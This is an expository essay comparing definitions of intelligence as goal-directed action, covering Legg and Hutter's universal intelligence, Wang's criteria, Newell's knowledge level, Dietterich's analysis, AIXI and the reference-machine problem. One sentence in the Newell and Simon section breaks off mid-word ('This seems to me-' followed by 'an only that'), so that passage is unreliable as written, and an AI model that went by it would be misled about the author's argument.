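# Definitions of intelligence as optimal goal-directed action under limited resources, and where they disagree

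## What a definition of intelligence must specify

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and psychology define intelligence as the ability to act well in pursuit of goals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The computer scientist Pei Wang defined it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

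All three definitions are among the 70-odd that Legg and Hutter gathered from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter thought that many of these, suitably interpreted, are equivalent despite their different wording. Wang argued in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers use incompatible definitions, so progress towards one need not be progress towards another. Psychologists have not agreed on a definition either. When Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence in 1986, the answers diverged, as François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). To decide whether two definitions really differ, we need more detail than a single sentence can hold, and a small vocabulary for describing it.

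### Agents and environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain the vocabulary with a gambling game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and the game continues.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the coin game |
|---|---|---|
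| Agent | Anything that receives inputs and chooses actions | The player |
| Environment | Whatever the agent acts on, which returns its percepts | The coins and the person who tosses them and pays out |
| Percept | An input to the agent | The sight of one head and one tail, and a dollar won |
| Action | An output of the agent | A guess of 0, 1 or 2 |
| Policy | The rule for what the agent does after each possible history of percepts and actions | Always guess 1 |
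| Goal | What the agent is trying to bring about | Winning as much money as possible |
| Reward | A number the environment sends the agent to say how well it is doing | 1 after a correct guess, 0 after a wrong one |
| Utility | A number that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent or its designer | For a player who needs a $1 bus fare and nothing else: 1 for winning $1 or more, 0 for winning nothing |
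| Expected utility | The average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability | 0.75 for the bus passenger who guesses 1 in each of two rounds |
| Resources | What the agent spends in order to act: computation, memory, time, energy or money | The seconds before the coins settle, and the memory for a tally of past rounds |

With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and always guessing 0 earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, two heads have probability *p*² and one head has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so always guessing 2 is the best policy when *p* exceeds two thirds. A player who tallies the results and switches guesses when the evidence is strong enough is also following a policy, one that depends on the history of play.

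Legg and Hutter write the policy as π(*a*ₖ | *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁ … *o*ₖ*r*ₖ), the probability of the agent's next action given its past observations (*o*), rewards (*r*) and actions (*a*). They describe the environment with a second probability function, μ, which gives the probability of each next percept, defined as an observation together with a reward. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible sequence of actions and percepts, and therefore the expected total reward, *V* = E(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …). *V* is the simplest formal measure of how well the agent does.

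Legg and Hutter use a reward signal because it avoids the problems with two alternatives they considered. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and telling the agent its goal would require more language than a dog or a cat has. With a reward signal, the agent's formal goal is always to collect reward, but anything can earn it, much as a trainer uses treats to teach different tricks. The drawback, which they concede when discussing tests on animals, is that a low score can mean either that the agent failed at the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

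Utility can be defined without a signal, and it can rank choices differently from their expected value in dollars. Suppose the bus passenger can choose between $1 for certain and an even chance of $3 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, $1.50, but its expected utility is 0.5, compared with 1 for the certain dollar.

Resources differ from the other items in the table because a policy doesn't specify them. Suppose one player keeps a running tally of heads while another recounts every past round before each guess. If their guesses always agree, they have the same policy and collect the same reward, so any measure built only from π and μ gives them the same score. Some researchers accept this on principle. In the 2023 revision of their textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth judge an agent solely by how it acts. Wang's notation includes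 a sequence for the agent's internal states, as well as sequences for percepts and actions. A measure that counts the resources used in thinking needs something similar, or a description of the program and the machine that runs it.

### What makes a definition good

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher proposes to state the aim of the research. By the dictionary standard, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but someone trying to build an intelligent system can't use it, because AI researchers have been doing many unrelated things. Legg and Hutter combined the two kinds by making a working definition from the features that recur across their collection of definitions: an agent interacting with an environment,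 success at some goal, and adaptation to different goals and environments.

A working definition can't be false in the way a report of usage can, but it can be a poor one. Wang takes his standard for judging one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had the same trouble with "probability" in 1950. Carnap called the vague everyday concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. Before proposing an explicatum, he set four requirements for it: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

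Wang's similarity criterion requires a definition of intelligence to stay close to the word's ordinary use. An ordinary human being must meet the definition, and it must not make animal, collective or extraterrestrial intelligence impossible by definition. It also must not include every useful program, since most people don't call a program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent. It can leave out some uses of the word, such as the advertiser's "intelligent" for "better".

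An exact definition settles whether something is intelligent, or at least helps judge to what degree. Definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" are not exact, because those words are no clearer than "intelligence". Mathematics doesn't fully solve this problem. The axioms of probability are precise, but people still disagree about what a probability is when they apply them.

A working definition, unlike a dictionary entry, must be fruitful, meaning that it should tell builders which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Wang's best example of a failure is defining AI as getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Under that definition, a problem stops counting as AI once a program solves it, so AI becomes whatever nobody has done yet. Wang's last requirement is simplicity, because a simpler concept is easier to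 use.

These requirements are matters of degree and can conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively. For instance, Wang finds Legg and Hutter's definition admirably exact and simple, but thinks it sacrifices similarity and fruitfulness to achieve this. Carnap's list therefore can't settle which definition is best, but researchers who use it have to state what their definition gives up.

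A definition that uses the word "similar" must also say in what respect things are similar, and Wang sorts approaches to AI by what the computer must share with a human being. Brain modellers want internal states, percepts and actions all to match. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, requires only the percepts and actions to match. Other researchers want the same answers to certain hard problems, or the same separate functions, such as planning and perceiving. A last group looks for one principle *F* that turns an agent's whole history of percepts into its whole history of actions, *A* = *F*(*P*). Defining intelligence as making the best possible decision belongs with this last group. Of the five approaches, this one is the least tied to human beings, but critics find it the hardest to believe because the things people call intelligent look too varied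 for one principle to cover.

### Four early definitions

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as physical strength and money.

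Newell and Simon argued in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture (published in 1976), that a machine that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for "general intelligent action", so they had to define that term. They meant action with the same scope as human action, where behaviour in any real situation is "appropriate to the ends of the system" and "adaptive to the demands of the environment", "within some limits of speed and complexity".

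In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, the roboticist James Albus (1991) defined intelligence as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". He called an action appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and defined success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal.

*Computational Intelligence and Knowledge*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), describes an intelligent agent as one that does what suits its circumstances and its goal, is "flexible to changing environments and changing goals", learns from experience, and makes appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations and finite computation".

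| | Goals | The world | Learning | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Goals in general | "The world" | Absent | Absent |
| Newell and Simon | The ends of the system | Any real situation | Present as adaptive behaviour | Some limits of speed and complexity |
| Albus | An ultimate goal with subgoals | Uncertain | Optional | Absent |
| Poole and colleagues | A goal that may change | Changing | Essential | Perception and finite computation |

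All four definitions include a goal, but none specifies what it means for a system to have one. According to *Rich Sutton*, a page of Matuschak's reading notes, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton raised this problem against McCarthy in 2016 by asking whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Sutton suggested, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of the system as having one. Albus had placed the goal outside the system, since designers and operators set it for a machine, and an animal's ultimate goal is to propagate its genes. Newell and Simon wavered between the two positions, because their lecture refers to ends "of the system" but also measures intelligence by the achievement of "stated ends", which somebody else may well have stated.

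The limits are also ambiguous. "Within some limits of speed and complexity" could mean that a system isn't faulted for failing at problems too big for it, or that a right answer doesn't count if it arrives too late. McCarthy's definition includes no limits, but when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, McCarthy took it as proof that the programmers did not understand the mechanisms involved. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which made up for a missing mechanism with many millions of times as much computation. Albus, by contrast, listed computing power first among the things that determine a system's degree of intelligence, ahead of its algorithms and the information in its memory. By Albus's account, a chess program becomes more intelligent when it runs on a faster machine, even though on McCarthy's view its programmers understand chess no better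 than before.

The definitions also differ on how simple a system can be and still count as intelligent. Albus wanted a scale that runs from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, and from an insect to Einstein, and he counted instinct even without any learning. Poole and colleagues call a thermostat an agent but doubt that people would call a worm intelligent. Albus's definition is too broad by Wang's similarity test, but he had a decent reason for the breadth. A definition that covers only behaviour nobody yet understands would cover less with every advance in understanding, and Wang finds the same flaw in defining AI by the problems only humans can solve.

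Newell and Simon themselves doubted that there was any single thing here to find. They wrote that there is no "intelligence principle", just as there is no vital principle that explains life. This seems to me-

an only that no one mechanism produces intelligent behaviour. A definition can still fix what such behaviour achieves and leave open what produces it, as their own sentence does.

### What the short definitions leave open

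Two people could agree on any one of these definitions and still disagree about which of two programs is more intelligent. To agree on that, they would first have to settle six questions.

1. Relative to what knowledge does the agent act well? A newcomer to the coin game guesses 1 in the first round, and the coins turn out to be heavily biased towards heads. Someone who knew about the bias would call the guess a mistake. On the newcomer's evidence there was nothing better to do. Albus's "probability of success" could mean either the chance given the actual coins or the chance given what the player knows.

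2. Over which tasks? "Always guess 1" is a perfect policy for fair coins and useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would need its engineers. Once more than one task counts, somebody has to decide which tasks those are and how much weight each one gets.

3. Under what time limit? There are two clocks here. One runs while the agent thinks, and in the coin game it stops when the coins settle. The other runs over the agent's whole career. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36. The second overtakes it at round 640.

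4. At what cost? A time limit leaves everything inside it free. A cost makes each second or each unit of energy count against the result, so that a slightly worse answer may be the better one if it is much cheaper.

5. With which goals? They might be the agent's own, its designer's or an observer's guess. They might also change halfway through, or conflict with each other, and most of the short definitions have nothing on either case.

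6. In what kind of changing world? Suppose that after a thousand rounds with fair coins someone quietly swaps in biased ones. The player with the long tally now has a thousand rounds of misleading evidence, and may take far longer to notice than a player who remembers only the last twenty. Had the coins stayed fair, the short memory would have been the handicap, since a chance run of heads could have talked that player out of the best guess.

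## Making full use of the knowledge one has

What an agent achieves depends on how much it knows and how well it uses that knowledge. Allen Newell used the word "intelligence" only for the second. Suppose the coins in the guessing game favour heads, and two heads come up in 16 of the first 20 rounds. A player who has kept a tally and still guesses 1 is being foolish, while a newcomer who makes the same guess and loses the same money is only uninformed.

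### The knowledge level

Engineers can describe the same computer as voltages in circuits, as bits moving between registers, or as a program working on symbols. Each description can be used without the others, so a programmer needn't know any electronics. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program. At this "knowledge level", an agent consists of the actions its body can perform, its goals and its knowledge. The description leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge and sets no limit on how much it can hold. The agent also keeps everything it learns.

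Newell then predicts what the agent does with a single law, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People rely on this all the time. If a woman knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, her friends don't need a theory of how her brain works to expect her to turn up.

The principle does not rank the actions that would achieve a goal. If two routes both lead to the restaurant, both are acceptable, and a preference for the shorter one has to come from a further goal, such as saving effort. Under auxiliary rules that Newell added, an agent with two goals prefers an action that achieves both, and it can use expected values from decision theory when outcomes are uncertain. But he denied that any set of additions would settle every case. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*,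 in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he will have to marry. An observer who knew everything the princess knows and wants still couldn't tell which door she would choose. Newell therefore called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" as a way of predicting behaviour.

Newell also defined "knowledge" in an unusual way, as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. It can't be a list of stored sentences, because no observer could say in advance where the list ends. Knowledge of a chess position, for example, includes whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, if the bishop moves, if the rook ever disappears, and so on. When an agent accepts a set of statements, Newell credits it with everything that follows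 from them.

### Two chess players with the same knowledge

Newell defined intelligence in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), as quoted in Augusto's *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (2021): "A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system." That is, a system is intelligent to the degree that it behaves as if it used all its knowledge to pursue its goals. Newell's sentence had already appeared in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, a 1989 chapter by Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird about Soar, the program with which they hoped to reach general intelligence.

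A chess position shows how this works. White has a queen on e4, a rook on e1 and a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a queen on b2, a rook on d8 and a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move and has a mate in two. The queen goes to e8 with check, Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook, and White's rook takes back on e8. The black king can't escape because its own pawns shut it in.

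Two people take White's side in turn. Both know the rules, want to win, and have learnt that a queen is worth more than a rook. Player A finds the mate. Player B notices that Black could take the queen on e8, stops analysing that line and pushes a pawn, which gives Black time to defend. The rules were all B needed to find the mate, so an agent that used all of B's knowledge would have played the winning move. B has therefore shown less intelligence than A here, despite having no less knowledge.

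B differs from a program that lets a won game end in a draw because nobody gave it the rule about repeated positions. Newell used the example of this program to explain what programmers mean when they blame a lack of knowledge. They mean that no amount of processing of the data it has would lead the program to the right move. The program lacks knowledge, but it may be as intelligent as A.

The same reasoning oddly implies that a very simple system can be perfectly intelligent. A thermostat that registers a cold room and switches on the boiler has used everything it knows, if it can be said to know anything. Rosenbloom and colleagues hold that perfect intelligence requires a complete lack of internal resource limits, and that physical systems can't reach it. But they mean systems with large bodies of knowledge and a wide range of goals, both of which a thermostat lacks.

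They handle such cases by separately measuring generality, which is the range of interactions a system can have with its environment, goals it can have, and knowledge it can acquire and use. The thermostat gets the highest possible score for intelligence and almost none for generality. Few people would use the word "intelligent" this way, which counts against the definition because Wang requires definitions to be close to ordinary use. Legg and Hutter instead include the wide range of environments in their definition of intelligence.

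John Laird, who co-wrote the 1989 chapter, later brought this line of thought to the debate over Wang's definition in his commentary "Intelligence, Knowledge and Human-like Intelligence", published alongside Wang's response in Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020), *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*. The separation in the 1989 chapter is useful in that debate because people who argue about whether a narrow but excellent program is intelligent may agree on how well it uses its knowledge and differ only over how much breadth "intelligent" implies.

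### Who decides what a system knows

An observer must establish that B had some knowledge before saying that B failed to use it. *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, describes Newell's method as applying the principle of rationality in reverse. The observer watches what the system does and attributes to it knowledge and goals that would make the behaviour rational.

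Many combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behavior. Dietterich's example is Garfield, the cartoon cat, who opens a refrigerator and eats everything inside. Garfield may be hungry and know that refrigerators hold food, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless somebody empties it. Observers dismiss the second explanation because it conflicts with what they know about refrigerators, so their description of the cat depends partly on their own knowledge.

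A worse difficulty for a definition of intelligence is that the principle can also be used in reverse, to infer knowledge and goals from behaviour. We can explain B's pawn move by saying that B didn't know about the mate, or that B knew and wanted a longer game, and B acted rationally in either case. If an observer always attributes whatever knowledge and goals make the behaviour rational, every system will count as perfectly intelligent, and the definition won't distinguish more intelligent systems from less intelligent ones.

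So the evidence for what a system knows has to come from something other than the act being judged. There is plenty for B, because B can explain how rooks move and has won other games with the same kind of mate. Dietterich offers a more general test, which he calls the computational-closure knowledge level. We imagine giving the system unlimited computation before it acts, and attribute to it the knowledge that its choices would then reveal. Nobody can run this test literally, but a programmer can often tell from the code whether more computation would change a program's choice. The test is harder to apply to people, since a person with unlimited time to think might also have new ideas about what is worth wanting.

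According to Newell, the knowledge an observer attributes to a structure, such as a text or a diagram, is whatever that observer can learn from it. A grandmaster who watches B will therefore find more missed opportunities than a beginner would, and will rate B's use of the rules lower.

### Consequences that nobody has time to draw

Philosophers had long considered, and mostly given up, the idea that a person knows everything that follows from what they accept, because counterexamples are easy to find. Newell accepted the counterexamples. His description works badly for someone who has just met a new set of mathematical axioms, but it works well for predicting that a person can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. He still thought his description a respectable approximation, because a second theory, about the program and its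 search through possible solutions, can explain where real behaviour falls short of it.

This seems right as a defence of a method of prediction, but it is less convincing as a defence of a definition of intelligence, as chess again shows. The rules of chess determine the outcome of every position under perfect play, and anyone with enough computation could work it out from them. On Newell's account, someone who learnt the rules this morning therefore already knows which moves win, just as the world champion does. Apart from what they know about their opponents, the whole difference between the two players then counts as a difference in intelligence, although most people would say that the champion knows far more about chess.

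One could repair this by crediting players only with the consequences they could work out in the time available. If B had an hour for the move, B knew about the mate and overlooked it, but if B had only two seconds, B may never have known. The line between ignorance and stupidity then depends on the time limit, which the definition doesn't fix. Newell noted that people handle this only roughly in everyday psychology. They assume that others forget things and draw conclusions only if they think them through, but have no good way of determining which conclusions those will be.

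A related problem is that the phrase "to the degree" lets imperfect agents count as intelligent, as any usable definition must, but doesn't say how to measure the degree. It leaves open, for instance, whether a player who misses one mate-in-two is further from the ideal than a player who misses ten mates-in-nine. Newell's slogan, that a representation equals knowledge plus access, indicates that such a measure would have to include access. Access takes computation, and a system may need little computation to use some parts of its knowledge and a great deal to use others. B's representation of chess, for example, contained the mate, but B didn't find it in time.

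In their earlier Turing lecture, Newell and Simon wrote that intelligence, for a system with limited processing resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". They were thinking of search, where a program that can't examine every candidate solution shows intelligence by generating the likely ones early. Even a program that does this as well as its hardware allows falls short of the knowledge-level ideal whenever its knowledge implies a conclusion it can't reach. Later researchers avoided this shortfall by comparing an agent with the best program its own machine can run.

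### Whether learning counts

Newell defines intelligence as the use of knowledge one already has. Some kinds of learning count under this definition, and Dietterich identifies them. But a system that never learns could still be fully intelligent, which would be a strange result for the many researchers who consider learning central to intelligence.

His main example is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but slowly. Given an example of a safe stack, it proves why the stack is safe and turns the proof into a quick rule, such as comparing the two objects' volumes multiplied by their densities. The program is much faster after this training, but with unlimited computation it would have given the same answers before, so at the knowledge level it has learnt nothing. A simple database,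 by contrast, does gain knowledge when a user types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, though few people would call this learning.

Newell's definition and Dietterich's distinction together imply that the stacking program becomes more intelligent, because it can now use immediately what it previously had to prove at length, while the database only becomes better informed. Someone who studies a large textbook might even become less intelligent for a while, because they will fail to draw many of the consequences of what they have learned.

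Soar learns in much the same way as the stacking program. When it lacks the knowledge to proceed, it sets a subgoal, solves it, and stores a rule that gives the result directly next time. Its designers call this chunking. Dietterich argues that chunking makes Soar faster but doesn't solve the problem of acquiring new knowledge. Rosenbloom and colleagues reported new results on getting Soar to acquire facts through chunking, but conceded that significant questions remained about facts and memories of past events.

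Three decades later, Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, gave the two abilities different names. Immediate intelligence is what the mind of a rational agent yields, where a rational agent chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout the agent's life, where learning means turning sensations into memories. A third level, full-spectrum intelligence, adds much else that human beings have, including language, self-awareness and collaboration. Newell's definition covers immediate intelligence, while a definition that requires learning concerns cumulative intelligence. Rosenbloom also specified that a rational agent chooses the "best" actions, a word Newell did not use in his principle.

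Rosenbloom suggests that learning could be a long-term form of rationality, concerned with future decisions as well as the present one. Newell's framework allows for this, since an agent's actions can add to its knowledge. If a coin player knows that the coins may be biased, that a thousand rounds remain and that a tally would reveal the bias, then the player also knows that keeping a tally will lead to more money. A player who knows this but keeps no tally leaves knowledge unused, just as B did.

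A player who feels certain that the coins are fair has no such reason to keep count. But fair coins would show two heads in at least 16 of 20 rounds only about once in 2.6 million attempts, so a player who remembers the rounds and understands chance could work out that the certainty was misplaced. The reply therefore covers a good deal of learning, but only where the agent already knows enough to see that learning will be useful. An infant learns its first language without first concluding that listening will be useful. Anyone who thinks the infant's learning is itself a mark of intelligence, and not just a source of knowledge that an intelligent agent can use, needs a different definition.

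## Success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's definition also works for the infant because, although it counts only success, it counts it in environments that the agent doesn't know beforehand, where doing well usually takes learning. They turned their sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula that gives every agent a single number, its universal intelligence.

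### From a sentence to a formula

The agent and the environment take turns indefinitely. The probability of each new percept can depend on the whole history, so an environment may reward a move made a thousand rounds earlier or change its rules partway through.

Over endless rounds the total reward may be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing agents. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, for example by 5% per round. But at this rate an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any rate there is some task that requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess in round *k* earns a reward of 2^(−*k*). Always guessing 1 then has an expected total of 0.5, and always guessing 0 has 0.25. Another environment might spread its reward evenly over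 a million rounds, which would favour an agent that explores for the first thousand.

They also require that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities. The environment can still involve chance, since a program can calculate that each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half even though it cannot predict the tosses. The requirement excludes environments with no finite description, most of which have little structure for an agent to learn.

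Infinitely many environments remain, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

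Someone who favours simple explanations can still be unlucky. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner then pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer. It does better on average under their measure, which gives simpler games more weight, because a game in which the questioner keeps paying is simpler to describe than the same game with a gun in round 13.

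To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low *K*, because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

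where the sum runs over all the admitted environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. *K* says how long an environment takes to describe, which is different from how hard it is to do well there. An intricate world that pays full reward whatever the agent does has a high *K* and is perfectly easy.

### Two agents in three environments

Suppose that there were only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long.

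| Environment | Weight | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward | Added to X's score | Added to Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.0250 |
| B (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| C (10 bits) | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.128 | 0.042 |

Agent Y earns more total reward, but agent X's universal intelligence is three times as high because environment A has 128 times the weight of environment C. Y's perfect performance in C adds only a thousandth of a point to its score.

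*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias toward simple environments. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore master many complex tasks and barely raise its score. Legg and Hutter would reply that this is how Occam's razor is supposed to work, but the razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same evidence. It is less obvious that simple tasks should also count for more in a measure of intelligence.

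### From a random agent to AIXI

Nobody can calculate the sum, but Legg and Hutter argue that it puts some agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low despite being superb at chess, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue is useless at everything else.

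A very simple learner beats both Deep Blue and the random agent. It keeps a table of what reward followed each action after each observation, and takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, which lets it pick up some regularity in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter never compare Deep Blue with the random agent directly, but they call the random agent the least intelligent of those that aren't trying to fail, which would put Deep Blue above it. That ranking isn't obvious, because in a game that rewards the player whenever its action differs from the previous one, random play between two actions collects half the reward, while a machine stuck on one action collects none.

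The simple learner does badly in that game too, since its table doesn't record its own last action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can find the winning pattern, but it is still short-sighted. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down in the next round. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb, so it ranks higher again.

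They present each improvement as a general gain, because the better learner can adapt to every regularity that the weaker one can. The resulting order is plausible, but they haven't proved it. A longer table has more entries to fill, so it takes longer to learn, and a slow learner loses a lot in environments that give most of their reward early. They don't claim to know where a human would rank, but suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

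AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, is at the top. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with prior probabilities given by the weights 2^(−*K*). After each percept, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action over the environments that still fit, and takes the first step of the best course. If A, B and C were the only possibilities, AIXI would begin with odds of 128 to 32 to 1. A percept that could never occur in A would leave odds of 32 to 1 between B and C. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action that helps to tell B from C raises the reward it can expect later.

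The formula scores an agent by the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, where each environment's chance of being drawn is its weight. AIXI gets the highest score because it is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI beyond the human level whose authors include Legg and Hutter, notes that no other agent has a higher average under these weights, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure or for AIXI.

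### Why not weight all environments equally?

The choice of weights would matter less if there were a neutral way to make it. For a finite set of tasks, the obvious candidate is equal weights, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that when the set includes every possible task, equal weights give all learners the same average performance on unseen data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of this result by counting.

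Their example is a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must guess what 0 gives. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer, including 0, which most people would guess. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely has therefore learnt nothing about 0 or any other number it hasn't seen. Averaged over all the functions, no method of guessing beats any other.

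The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds concluded from Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't have. They are right, but their answer depends entirely on the unequal weights, which therefore need justification.

Experience alone can't do this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with one of the functions fixed in its genes. The right response is always to return the number received, and a creature that gets one wrong dies. After three days of tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those numbers. If the original population contained every function equally often, they do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection can only work with a bias already present in the original population. Real evolution had such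 a bias, because functions that simple molecular machinery can compute turn up more often than others.

### A badly chosen reference machine

Legg and Hutter's bias comes from program length, which depends on the computer that runs the programs, which they call the reference machine. Something that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another.

A second machine might describe C in 3 bits but need 10 for A. The agents behave as before, but X now scores 0.9/1024 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/8, or about 0.029. Y scores 0.2/1024 + 0.5/32 + 1.0/8, or about 0.141, which makes it the more intelligent of the two.

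The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is an invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length to *K*. A few hundred extra bits make little difference to how far a million-bit file can shrink, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so *c* extra bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^*c*. A change of only 7 bits was enough to swap A and C, and practical interpreters are much longer than that.

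*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed the full extent of the problem, using discounted rewards and a slightly larger class of environments. Leike and Hutter point out that the invariance theorem does limit how much the choice of machine affects prediction. When a predictor uses weights like these on a computable sequence, the number of mistakes it makes is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, so a different machine can add only a fixed number. No such theorem holds for action. A forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If it starts out convinced that opening a certain door would be fatal, it never opens the door, so it never learns that it was wrong.

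Leike and Hutter's main construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose. It adds one "hell" environment to the usual mixture. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, hell produces the same percepts as the usual mixture would. After the first departure, the reward is zero forever. Leike and Hutter then choose a reference machine on which hell has a very short program, so that it starts with, say, 99% of the probability.

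While AIXI obeys, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so experience can't change their relative probability. Disobeying would yield no reward under the 99% hypothesis and at most 1 under the other, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys for as long as it expects obedience to yield more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect dogmatic. If the prior enforces a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half right.

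The results for the intelligence score are just as bad.

- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as we like to the minimum in a test built on another.
- For any AIXI, a tester can find a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where its first move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing at all, comes within a hair of the top score on some machine.

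AIXI is also Pareto optimal, a more modest property meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, prove that every policy has this property, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish other policies. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

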